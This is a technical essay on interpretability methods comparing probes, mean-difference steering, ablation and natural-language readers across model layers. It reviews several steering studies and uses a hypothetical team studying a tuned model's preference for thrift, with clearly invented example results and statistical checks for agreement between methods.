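Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and thrifty texts differ from costly ones by (2, 0.5) on average. Within each group, the first number varies a lot (variance 4) and the second varies little (variance 0.25), independently of the first. The mean difference points mostly along the first number. For sorting texts, though, a small, reliable difference can be more useful than a large, noisy one. The Fisher discriminant, which is the best possible probe when both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance:

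(2/4, 0.5/0.25) = (0.5, 2)

This points mostly along the second number. The cosine between the two directions is

(2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2)/(√4.25 × √4.25) = 2/4.25 ≈ 0.47

When we pick one text at random from each group, the Fisher probe ranks the thrifty one higher 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the mean difference. The two directions differ much more when we use them to steer. A push of length 1 changes the first number by 0.97 along the mean difference and by 0.24 along the Fisher direction. The mean difference is four times better at steering if the later layers use the first number to choose between options, but the Fisher direction is four times better if they use the second. We can't determine which number they use from the probes' accuracy.

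A probe can even give weight to a number that the concept doesn't affect. Suppose the first number is thrift plus the length of the question, and the second is length alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves thrift, so the ideal probe has weights (1, −1), even though thrifty and costly texts have the same second number on average. Steering along this probe would raise the first number and lower the second, whereas an increase in thrift would raise only the first.

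### Directions between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two. They add a constant λ to every variance before dividing. With λ = 0 the result is the Fisher direction, and with a very large λ all the divisors are nearly equal, so the result is the mean difference. In the example above, λ = 2.125 (the average of the two variances) gives

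(2/6.125, 0.5/2.375) ≈ (0.33, 0.21)

which already has a cosine of 0.95 with the mean difference. Real activations have thousands of correlated numbers, so the researchers apply the same idea to the full matrix of variances and covariances.

The experiments used three instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The data were true and false answers to trick questions for truthfulness, and Yelp reviews for sentiment. As in *STEERCHECK*, the experiments compared steering directions when their side effects on neutral text were equal.

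In all six combinations of model and concept, probes worked best with λ near the average variance, ranking a random pair of texts correctly 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction with λ at the average variance moved the model only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. In Gemma, the mean difference was barely better than chance at separating true answers from false ones (60%), yet steering along it clearly made true answers more likely.

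Some of the apparent agreement between probes and the mean difference in the sentiment results came from a mismatch between texts. The best probes initially steered about as well as the mean difference, unlike in the other results, but the researchers had fitted them on longer passages than the ones they steered. When they used the same text for both, the direction at the average variance steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the mean difference, down from 76% to 100%.

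They then repeated the comparison at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay nearer the mean difference than the best probes did. The exception was layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The count somewhat overstates the evidence, because neighbouring layers of one model aren't independent tests and the rule allowed the two sets of best directions to overlap, as they did in four of the 59 cases. The probes also came from a formula, so the result might not hold for probes trained in the usual way.

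An earlier benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), did use trained probes. According to Sadeghi and Becker, it found that probes and mean differences could detect concepts equally well but differ in how well they steered them. *AxBench* scored each text by its highest-scoring token. When Sadeghi and Becker applied this scoring to directions fitted on the last token, detection got worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. The choice of token can therefore affect a comparison of reading and steering as much as the choice of direction.

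For a third concept, the size of the gap depended on the model. Sadeghi and Becker built directions for questions the models couldn't answer correctly, and steered towards "unknown" to make the models say "I don't know". On questions where a model gave varying wrong answers, steering along the mean difference raised the rate of that response by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering along the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18. Declining to answer is closer to a disposition than sentiment is, and Qwen and Gemma responded about equally to both directions.

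The thrift team has used the mean difference for steering and ablation, and would be wise to keep doing so. If it also fits a probe at layer 20 and finds a cosine of 0.3 with the mean difference, the two methods may still have found the same value, because the probe's direction may differ only to avoid noise.

### Carrying a direction into another model

If the thrift team finds a direction in one model, it might hope to use the same direction in another. The activations of two models have different coordinates and often different lengths, so the team would first need a map between them. Sadeghi and Becker fitted one on neutral text:

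h_B ≈ M·h_A + b

A steering vector v from model A is a displacement, so it becomes Mv in model B, where M maps A's coordinates to B's. A probe scores activations, so to use A's probe on B, we have to translate B's activations back into A's coordinates and score them there.

Probes transferred between the three models kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. At first sight, reading a concept transfers between models better than steering it does.

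The scale exaggerates this difference, because a probe that ranks 97% of pairs correctly can lose a third of the separation between the groups and still rank about 90% correctly, keeping 84% of its above-chance performance. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation instead, transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of it and beat steering in nine of 12 comparisons. The map also fitted text about truthfulness and sentiment much worse than neutral text, which could explain some of the loss in steering. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive under the categories they had set in advance. The result is still a useful warning against assuming that a value found by reading one model can be steered equally well in another.

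### Whether the best layers differ

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found a similar mismatch between locating a fact in a model and changing it. The paper compared causal tracing, which restores activations layer by layer to see where a model seems to recall a fact, with how well editing the weights of a given layer changed the same fact. The tracing results gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit. Editing can succeed at a layer that isn't where the model normally retrieves the fact, just as steering can produce thrift in a model that was never trained to be thrifty.

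In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared where emotions are read and where they are steered in three models that accept text, audio and images. They challenge the common practice of choosing the steering layer by how well a probe works there. Abootorabi and colleagues chose their layer for value vectors in much this way.

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers, the probe was most accurate at the last one, layer 27. The researchers steered the model towards joy and used a separate classifier to rate how joyful its text was, on a scale from 0 to 1:

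| Where they steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| Layer 18 only | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| Layer 27 only | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The paper's headline result is that steering in the middle-to-late layers was about 26 times as strong as steering at the best layer for reading. That ratio is 0.549, the effect of four pushes, divided by 0.021, the effect of one. Each of the four pushes was 12% of the activation's length, and all were added to the same residual stream. Four separate effects of 0.152 would add up to 0.608, so the larger total push could account for most of the difference between the first two rows.

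Layer for layer, the comparison is 0.152 against 0.021. Wang and colleagues call this a sevenfold change, but the interval for layer 18 just includes zero and the two intervals overlap. The ratio also means very little when the smaller number could be zero. Their sweep of all 28 layers, with 100 texts per setting, is better evidence. Steering towards joy peaked at layer 18 with a change of 0.194, and effects were near zero in the last three layers. Anger peaked at layer 17 (0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (0.040). The last layers of this model seem to be poor places to steer emotion, although the probe reads it best there.

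Whether this counts as a separation between reading and steering depends on the measure. The researchers set two criteria before running the comparison and required only one to hold. The first was a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers. It failed in all three models, with correlations of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36, so layers that were better for reading tended to be somewhat better for steering too. The second was a gap of at least five layers between the peak in probe accuracy and the peak in steering effect. It held in all three models, with gaps of 7, 10 and 9 layers.

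A gap between peaks is less informative when one of the curves is nearly flat at the top. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, where the combined steering effect peaked at the same strength. Choosing the first layer where the probe was close to its best accuracy would therefore have given the best layer for steering. The problem is more with choosing the highest point of the probe's curve than with using probes at all.

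Wang and colleagues also claim that the best depth for steering is stable across models, because it fell between 0.48 and 0.74 of the way up in all three, while the best depth for reading ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. The steering range is 0.26 wide, and three layers picked at random would fall within a range that narrow about one time in six. One of the three models, MiniCPM-o-4.5, also hardly responded to steering. Steering four of its layers together changed joy by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so its apparent best layer may just reflect noise.

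Their explanation is that steering works while a representation is stable but the output words are not yet settled. With the logit lens, they found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 most likely words at layer 23 in Qwen, a few layers after steering was most effective. They turned this explanation into a formula that multiplies a layer's readability by the number of layers remaining. Its predicted steering peak was exact in one model, within one layer in another and off by nine layers in the third, although they had fitted two parameters separately for each model to predict a single peak.

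### When late steering fails and when it works

The layer sweep by Sadeghi and Becker tests this explanation in a different setting, because it covers two concepts in the same models. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The reading columns show how accurately the best direction ranks a pair of texts. The steering columns show the effect of steering with the mean difference, measured in different units for each concept.

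| Layer | Truthfulness: reading | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: reading | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Truthfulness and sentiment both remain easy to read from layer 10 upwards, but steering for truthfulness loses almost all its effect, while steering for sentiment gets stronger and then levels off. The researchers set the limit on side effects separately at each layer, so the steering effects aren't strictly comparable across layers. For truthfulness, though, the limit was higher at layer 28 than at layer 14, so a tighter limit can't explain the loss of effect.

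The truthfulness columns fit the account Wang and colleagues give, but the sentiment columns don't. One likely reason is that Sadeghi and Becker scored steering differently for the two concepts. For truthfulness, they measured how much more likely the model was to produce a complete true answer than the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds of words like "great" over words like "terrible" right after "Overall, the experience was". A push near the output can raise the score of "great" directly, with no further computation. Making one whole sentence likelier than another for the right reason is harder with such a push, because the two may share most of their words and differ only in what they claim.

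The concept and the measurement changed together, so we can't be sure which one matters. The researchers could separate them by scoring whole positive and negative reviews, or by testing truthfulness with questions that have one-word answers.

### Vectors that steer but cannot be decoded

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the opposite mismatch, in which steering works but reading fails. Nadaf used function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. To compute one for antonyms, for instance, Nadaf averaged the activations at the last token of prompts with worked examples, then subtracted the average for prompts without them. Adding this vector should make the model answer "cold" to a question about "hot" that comes with no examples.

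Nadaf tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities. To test reading, Nadaf applied the logit lens at every layer and checked whether the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens. Each method passed if it succeeded more than 10% of the time with its best setting.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
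| Logit lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf found answers that could be steered but not read, having expected the reverse. The most striking case was capital cities in the base version of Llama, where steering reached 88% accuracy and the logit lens did not exceed 5.6% at any layer. Nadaf concludes that steering can act through parts of the activation that the model's output matrix can't decode.

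The evidence for this case is weaker than it looks. The lens test checks only for the first token of the answer, and in the main comparison it is applied to a run without steering. The steering score accepts the answer anywhere in the next five tokens. Nadaf also applied the lens while steering the same model, and it found the answer in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer, including the last one. But at the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own prediction of the next token, so a model about to write "Paris" must give that token a high score there. Most of the correct answers therefore probably came a few tokens later, after a word such as "the", or began with a token that the lens test didn't count. Either would lower the lens score even if the output matrix could decode the answer.

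In one Mistral model, on a task about the colours of objects, the lens found the answer 1.2% of the time when reading the unsteered run and 91.8% of the time when reading the steered run. A fair comparison of reading and steering should use the same run of the model and score the same tokens.

Nadaf also tried a stronger reader, a small neural network trained on the activations, and compared it with an identical network trained on randomly shuffled answers, to show how well such a network could do without using the input. The network trained on the real answers found the answer in five of the ten steering-only cases. One was capital cities in base Llama, at layer 2, so the information was present there. Three of the other five cases involved the colours of objects, and for these the test was inconclusive because the network trained on shuffled answers did just as well. There are so few common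 colours that a network can put the right one in its top ten without any information about the object.

The gap between the layers where steering works and where the answer can be read is more convincing. On the past-tense task in Llama's instruction-tuned version, steering worked best around layer 14 on average, while the answers first showed up in the lens at layer 24. Nadaf also decoded the vectors themselves into words and got mostly nonsense, even for tasks where steering with them was over 90% accurate. The vector for giving a word's first letter was a partial exception, since it decoded into single letters, though not the correct ones. These results would make sense if a function vector represents something like "find the past tense", which the model then needs many layers to carry out.

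On this view, the logit lens missed the vectors because it detects answers rather than instructions. A natural-language reader might do better, since it could describe the activation as "looking for an antonym", but Nadaf didn't test one. The thrift team should use its reader to check for both instructions and answers. At layer 12, a description that mentions comparing costs might match the effect of steering there, even if no description mentions the slow bus until layer 28.

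### Descriptions that fit only some strengths

Labels for sparse-autoencoder features are closer than probes to a natural-language reader, because they describe part of an activation in words. Researchers often check a label by steering with its feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this check covers only one cell of a larger grid. They varied the strength, and also steered with combinations of features and with random directions.

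One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model was disclaiming human experience. Turning the feature up reduced the rate of disclaimers on questions about the model's identity, from 87.5% without steering to zero at the highest strength. The label therefore did not describe the feature's effect on the output. At half that strength, the model sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving a disclaimer.

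Some of this effect is damage, because only a minority of the answers in the philosopher's voice were fully coherent. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where turning down a feature with a similar label replaced the disclaimer with a voice that spoke of "we", and the text passed every coherence check. Such switches may be rare. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked features in Qwen and found no others that stayed coherent, though they attribute this to how easily Qwen's text broke down at the steering strengths that changed its style.

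In their work on coherence, automatic detectors that look for loops and abnormal lengths flagged no broken text in some settings where word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. The thrift team should therefore check word variety as well as readability in any steering sweep, or it might count a repetitive answer about saving money as a thrifty choice.

The researchers also pushed the model away from three features related to philosophy, self-disclaimers and wonder. It could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre when they pushed away from one feature at a time, but when they pushed away from all three at once, its instructions lost their content and filled up with placeholder words. The joint push was nearly twice as long as each single one, so they compared it with random pushes that changed the activation's length and angle by about the same amount. Their strictest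 detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers after the joint push and in 6 of 2,400 after random pushes, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the damage.

None of the three labels mentions recipes or tyres. A label based on the texts that activate a feature most can describe those texts accurately but miss what the model loses without the feature. A natural-language reader that describes the layer 20 activation as "looking for the cheaper option" could have the same problem. The thrift team should steer at that layer at several strengths, in both directions, before assuming the description captures what the activation does.

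### When easy separation predicts strong steering

The comparisons so far have mostly found a mismatch between reading and steering, but Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a strong connection. They computed CAA vectors for 38 multiple-choice datasets in six models. Seven datasets concerned safety, five concerned truthfulness, and 26 concerned personas, which are closer to values than most of the concepts above.

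For each dataset and layer, they measured how well the two kinds of answer separated, using a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖m‖² / (total variance of the first group + total variance of the second)

Here m is the mean difference. In the two-number example, ‖m‖² is 4.25 and each group has a total variance of 4.25, so the ratio is 4.25/8.5 = 0.5. Steerability, measured on separate questions, is the slope of a line relating the model's preference for the target answer to steering strength.

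Within each model, the correlation between how well the answers separate and how well steering works was between 0.69 and 0.82. It was still 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai removed differences between datasets, and also 0.74 when they removed differences between layers. The first result matters most for location, because it means that for a given set of examples, the layers that separate the answers better tend to steer better. The correlation is weaker when we consider only how the layers rank, at 0.56.

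Part of the correlation between SNR and steerability could come from how they are measured. If the vector keeps its natural length, as it does in ordinary CAA, a larger mean difference raises the SNR and also makes each unit of steering change the activations more. But a measure based on the average cosine between the mean difference and the differences within individual pairs doesn't depend on the vector's length, and its correlations with steerability were nearly as high, at 0.63 to 0.82. Vector length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

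To find out why separation might matter, the researchers generated artificial activations by mixing a known direction with random others. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the known direction. Clean separation therefore plausibly helps by giving a better estimate of the vector, but the researchers chose the true direction in this data. In a real model, the examples could separate cleanly along a direction for writing style or for the answer letter, as Gao and colleagues' relabelling experiment showed. The researchers couldn't have detected this here because all their steering scores come from multiple-choice options.

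These results are compatible with the failure of late steering for truthfulness because the two studies measured separation differently. A good probe filters out the noisy parts of an activation, so it can remain accurate when the mean difference is small compared with the total variance. The SNR includes all of that variance. This would explain why the SNR predicts steering better than probe accuracy does. Gemma's truthfulness vector is hard to reconcile with this theory, however, because it steered well even though true and false answers overlapped heavily along it.

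The thrift team can use the SNR to choose which layers to steer first, since computing it takes only the 200 texts they already used to compute the vector. But even if the SNR is high at layer 28, the team would still need to run the steering experiment there to find out whether steering works.

### Why studies find different best depths

The best depth for steering varies widely across studies. In their audit of 17 models, Wu, Zhao and Chen selected a depth about 0.8 of the way up the network, which is near one end of the range, and Nadaf's function vectors are near the other.

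| Study | What they steered | How they scored it | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Short tasks, in Llama | Right answer within a few tokens | About 0.16 to 0.43 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Truthfulness | Likelihood of whole answers | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Wang and colleagues | Emotion | Classifier's rating of written text | 0.48 to 0.74 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Sentiment | Odds of positive words coming next | 0.50 to 0.88 |
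| Wu, Zhao and Chen | Mostly places, people and objects | Probability of related words | About 0.8 |

The order of the rows suggests that steering works best in early layers when the model still has to use the added vector, for example to recall a capital city, and in late layers when the score depends on a few words that the vector can favour directly. For free text about an emotion, the best layers are in between, since a classifier responds to joyful words but the model also has to build sentences around them. This pattern also fits Gao and colleagues' vectors, which favoured the old answer letters only in the later layers.

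Apart from scoring, the studies also differ in how they steered the models. Wu, Zhao and Chen considered no relative depth beyond 0.8. Nadaf added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, where it can affect later layers and later words. Wang and colleagues kept steering as the model generated each new token. Each study also used its own rule to make steering strength comparable between layers. The comparison between truthfulness and sentiment avoids most of these problems because it used the same models and steering method for both, but the concept and the score still changed together.

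The thrift team can separate the two with a single sweep, steering the original model with the same vector once at each layer. Each time, it would record how much more likely "cheaper" becomes as the next word and which option the model recommends in a full answer. If the effect on "cheaper" peaks at layer 28 and the effect on the recommendation peaks at layer 12, layer 12 would be the better place to look for something that affects the model's choices.

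## What each pattern of agreement or disagreement supports

Each of the three methods gives a yes or no at each layer in the thrift team's grid, so a layer can show eight patterns. As before, the team steers the original model and uses ablation and the natural-language reader on the tuned one. A yes from steering or ablation means the number of thrifty choices clearly changes, and a yes from the reader means most of its descriptions mention thrift.

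| Steering | Ablation | Reader | Conclusion it favours | Main rival explanation | Experiment to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model's thrift runs through this site | The site serves an earlier step, such as noticing prices | Steer and ablate while asking which option costs less |
| Yes | Yes | No | Thrift runs through the site, but the reader misses it | The direction carries something else that affects choices, such as a blunt manner | Strengthen the direction and see whether the reader then mentions thrift or bluntness |
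| Yes | No | Yes | Thrift is present here, but the model has other routes to the same choice | The model doesn't use this information, and only an unnaturally large push has an effect | Ablate other layers as well, and steer with a push of natural size |
| Yes | No | No | The push works through a mechanism that the tuned model doesn't use for its thrift | The tuned model uses it but has a backup, and the reader misses it | Measure how far training moved the activations along the direction |
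| No | Yes | Yes | Thrift needs this site, but the site can't produce it alone | The steering vector was a poor one | Copy the tuned model's whole activation into the original model |
| No | Yes | No | The site does general work that any choice needs | The ablation pushed the activations to unnatural values | Reset the activations to the original model's level instead of zero |
| No | No | Yes | The site holds information about thrift that the model doesn't use | The reader guessed from the text of the question | Give the reader the original model's activations on the same questions |
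| No | No | No | The site doesn't carry thrift | All three tests were too weak | Plant a shift of known size and see which tests detect it |

The invented results for layer 20 fit the third row. Steering and the reader both gave clear results there, but removing the direction at that layer alone lowered the score only from 17 to 15. The team has already done half of the suggested follow-up by removing the direction from layer 20 upwards, which lowered the score to 10. It still needs to test steering with a push closer in size to the shift from training, because the push it used was ten times as large.

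These conclusions hold only for the kind of question the team asked. Zhao (2026) stresses this limit for both interventions in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Zhao also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a failed copy, such as the one in the fifth row. The copied activation may clash with its new surroundings, another circuit may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on more than that one activation.

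Some disagreements are due to chance. Suppose a site does contribute to the model's thrift, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting this. If the tests fail independently, all three succeed only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time, so almost half of such sites end up in the wrong row. The team should therefore repeat a surprising result on new questions before looking for an explanation.

### Measuring agreement

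Yes-or-no answers hide how strong each result is and how it changes from layer to layer. To compare two methods across layers, the team can rank the layers by each method's score and calculate the rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of layers, and D is the difference between a layer's two ranks. At layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, the steering scores were 9, 13, 16 and 14. The reader's gaps between the tuned and original models were 0, 1, 9 and 3. Both methods put the layers in the same order, so every D is zero and ρ = 1. If the reader had ranked layers 20 and 28 the other way round, ρ would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

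Four layers can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two rankings would match perfectly by chance about 4% of the time. Testing all 32 layers helps, but neighbouring layers usually get similar scores, so the results are not 32 independent measurements.

This similarity matters when we compare each method's top five layers. If both methods picked five of the 32 layers at random, they would share about 0.8 layers on average, and three or more only 2% of the time. But if each method's top five always formed an unbroken run, such as layers 18 to 22, two randomly placed runs would share three or more layers 17% of the time. An overlap of three is therefore weak evidence if the profiles are smooth.

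A shuffled baseline should preserve the smoothness of scores across neighbouring layers. The team can shift all of one method's layer scores by the same number of layers, wrapping from the last layer to the first, and recalculate the agreement at each of the 31 other positions. This keeps neighbouring scores together, except where the last layer joins the first. The real alignment would beat all 31 by chance about once in 32 tries.

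The usual measure of agreement between two directions is their cosine. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.017 for a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide. But activations vary much more along some directions than others. If all their variation were spread evenly over 50 dimensions, two unrelated mean-difference vectors would typically have a cosine of about 1/√50, or 0.14. A cosine of 0.1 would then be unremarkable, even though it is six times the typical value for random directions.

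The team can find the real chance level by randomly swapping the "thrifty" and "costly" labels within pairs, recomputing both directions and their cosine, and repeating this a few hundred times. If both directions come from the same texts, each round should use the same swaps for both, because shared texts can make even meaningless directions similar. A cosine near chance doesn't prove that two methods disagree about location, since Cheng and colleagues found vectors with cosines as low as 0.10 that worked through mostly the same connections.

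A reader produces words, which can't be compared directly with the thrift direction. With a natural language autoencoder, though, the team can edit a description, build a vector from it, and compare that vector with the thrift direction.

### When methods share a flaw

A high agreement score is worth much more if the methods could have gone wrong in different ways. Suppose the team divides the network into five bands of layers and considers each equally likely to be the main site of thrift. Each method picks the right band with probability 0.6 and each wrong band with probability 0.1, so one method alone gives 60% confidence. If three methods with independent errors all pick the same band, the probability that they are right is

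0.6³ / (0.6³ + 4 × 0.1³) = 0.216 / 0.220 ≈ 0.98

The term 4 × 0.1³ covers the four cases in which thrift is in another band and all three methods make the same mistake.

Now suppose the three methods share one contrast set, and whatever misleads one of them misleads them all. They always pick the same band, so consulting all three is no better than consulting one:

0.6 / (0.6 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.6

Even a partly shared flaw makes agreement much weaker evidence. If the methods behave like a single method half the time and independently the other half, the band they all pick is right only 67% of the time. If three independent methods split two to one, the band with two votes is right 80% of the time. A split among independent methods can therefore be better evidence than unanimity among methods that share a flaw.

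Nobody knows these accuracy rates for steering, ablation or readers. The team could estimate them by training 50 models, each with an adapter confined to one known band, and counting how often each method picks that band. The check would be imperfect because a change in one band may have its main effect in a later one. It would also give some idea of whether the methods' errors are independent. In the example, when two independent methods are both wrong, they pick the same wrong band a quarter of the time. If real methods did so three-quarters of the time, they would probably share a flaw.

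A case from evolutionary biology shows how easily experts can miss such a flaw. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of reaching it. For decades, biologists debated whether natural selection between groups, rather than individuals, matters much in evolution. Almost all of the twelve available mathematical models predicted that it would matter only in rare circumstances. Then the biologist Michael Wade found in experiments on flour beetles that group selection could overpower individual selection under a wide range of conditions.

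Wade reexamined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five. Each assumption alone made group selection look weaker. The models differed in many other ways and came from both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so their agreement had looked like strong evidence. Wimsatt blames a common habit of thinking of a group as nothing more than a collection of individuals.

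The thrift team's methods also share several assumptions. Steering and ablation use the same direction, derived from the same 200 texts. If the thrifty answers in those texts are blunter, the direction will capture bluntness too, which will affect both methods. The reader doesn't use the texts, but the team applies all three methods at the last token of the question. If the model computes its preference at an earlier token, all three could point to whichever layer copies the result to the last token. The problem is worse when a reader and a steering experiment start from the same vector, as they did in the study by Minder and colleagues.

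It isn't clear how different two methods must be for their agreement to count as additional evidence. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Menon distinguishes methods that rely on different materials, assumptions or theories from methods that are probabilistically independent, and argues that the first kind of difference isn't enough to justify the usual argument from agreement. An ablation and a reader work very differently, for example, yet both might fail on the same unusually worded questions.

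In a chapter of *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), Jacob Stegenga suggests that two methods should differ in the assumptions we have most reason to doubt. This rule is practical, although he doubts there is any general way to identify those assumptions. For thrift, the contrast texts are an obvious worry. One person could write the texts for steering, and another could write texts on different subjects for ablation. Both methods can safely use the same tuned model, since that model is what the team wants to study.

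Agreement can still be useful before the team has checked everything. Lehtinen (2024) argues in *Derivational Robustness and Independence* that agreement can raise our confidence in a result step by step without full independence, but that high absolute confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent.

Stegenga also points out that robustness offers no guidance when methods disagree, which he thinks is the more common situation. His example is influenza. Clinical experience suggests that it spreads through close contact, whereas mathematical models and some animal experiments suggest that it can travel long distances through the air. These results differ so much in form that there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other. The thrift team has a similar problem comparing a drop of seven thrifty choices with nine more mentions of cheapness in the reader's output.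 This is one reason to estimate how often each method is right.

### Comparing thrift with a second value

Steering, ablation and reading might all give higher scores in late layers for any value. Their thrift profiles would then match closely, but the match wouldn't be evidence about thrift. Sliding the profiles along the layers can't detect this kind of false agreement.

Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommended measuring at least two traits with at least two methods each and putting all the correlations in one table. Results for the same trait from different methods should agree more closely than results for different traits from the same method.

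Many tests failed badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently measured the children's general reputation more than any particular trait.

The thrift team can apply the same idea by training a new model to favour both thrift and privacy. The privacy questions offer two options at the same price, one of which reveals less personal information. The team runs every method for each value at all 32 layers, which gives six profiles, and calculates the rank correlation between each pair. Invented results might look like this:

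| | Steering, thrift | Steering, privacy | Ablation, thrift | Ablation, privacy | Reader, thrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, privacy | 0.79 | | | | |
| Ablation, thrift | 0.48 | 0.42 | | | |
| Ablation, privacy | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 | | |
| Reader, thrift | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.12 | |
| Reader, privacy | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The steering profile for thrift has a correlation of 0.48 with the ablation profile for thrift, but it matches ablation for privacy almost as well (0.44) and steering for privacy much better (0.79). The steering profile therefore seems to show mainly which layers of this model respond to steering.

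Ablation and the reader do seem to agree about something specific to each value. Their profiles have a correlation of 0.51 when both are for thrift and 0.53 when both are for privacy, but only 0.10 or 0.12 when one is for thrift and the other for privacy. If the team had studied only thrift, steering and ablation would have seemed to agree about as well as ablation and the reader.

Small differences in the table mean very little. Even if the 32 layers were independent, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, and similar scores in neighbouring layers make it wider. The team therefore can't tell whether 0.51 is really higher than the 0.45 between the two ablation profiles. Testing more values would help, and with at least three the team could also use another of Campbell and Fiske's criteria, that the traits should be related in the same way under every method.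 Schwartz's circle of values already predicts which profiles or directions should be most alike.

Privacy has little to do with money, so it makes the table easy to interpret, but it is also easy to tell apart from thrift. Campbell and Fiske warn that researchers can show that a measure differs only from the traits they have tested. Caution would be a good next comparison because it could easily explain some thrifty choices.

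Steering and the reader barely agree about thrift (0.21). For such cases, Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: both methods are inadequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing. The results in the table best fit the second, with steering measuring how responsive the layers are. It's also possible that thrift isn't a single thing. If it is divided like the motive and habits in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, which were easiest to read at different layers, steering and the reader could each be right about a different part of it.

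### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists interpret brain damage using a related pattern called a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs one ability and largely spares a second, while another injury does the reverse. For example, people with damage to part of the left frontal lobe often speak haltingly but understand speech fairly well. Damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, can leave speech fluent but comprehension poor.

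A single dissociation is weaker evidence than a double one, because one ability may be more fragile than the other. Suppose the model makes the thrifty choice in 17 of 20 thrift tests and the private choice in 17 of 20 privacy tests. Removing the thrift direction from the upper layers lowers these scores to 10 and 16. Perhaps any disturbance in those layers would affect thrift first. But if removing the privacy direction from the same layers gives 16 and 9, neither the fragility of thrift nor general damage to the model's ability to choose explains both results.

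The comparison needs ablations of similar size. Even then, later components may compensate for one ablation more than the other (self-repair), which could exaggerate or hide a dissociation. The team should also test the reverse by steering, which adds each direction instead of removing it. If steering along the thrift direction raises only thrift, and likewise for privacy, then steering and ablation both indicate that the values are separable. If steering along either direction raises both values, the directions probably share something, such as a general tendency to give responsible advice.

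Even a clean double dissociation doesn't show what a component does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip whose workings engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start.

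Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest included transistors that only one game needed. These transistors form parts of simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, and one game happens to depend on a certain circuit in a way that the others don't. The chip has no transistor for Donkey Kong, but an experimenter could still pick one needed only for that game and another needed only for Space Invaders, and report a perfect double dissociation. Jonas and Kording think the pattern would probably not carry over to other games.

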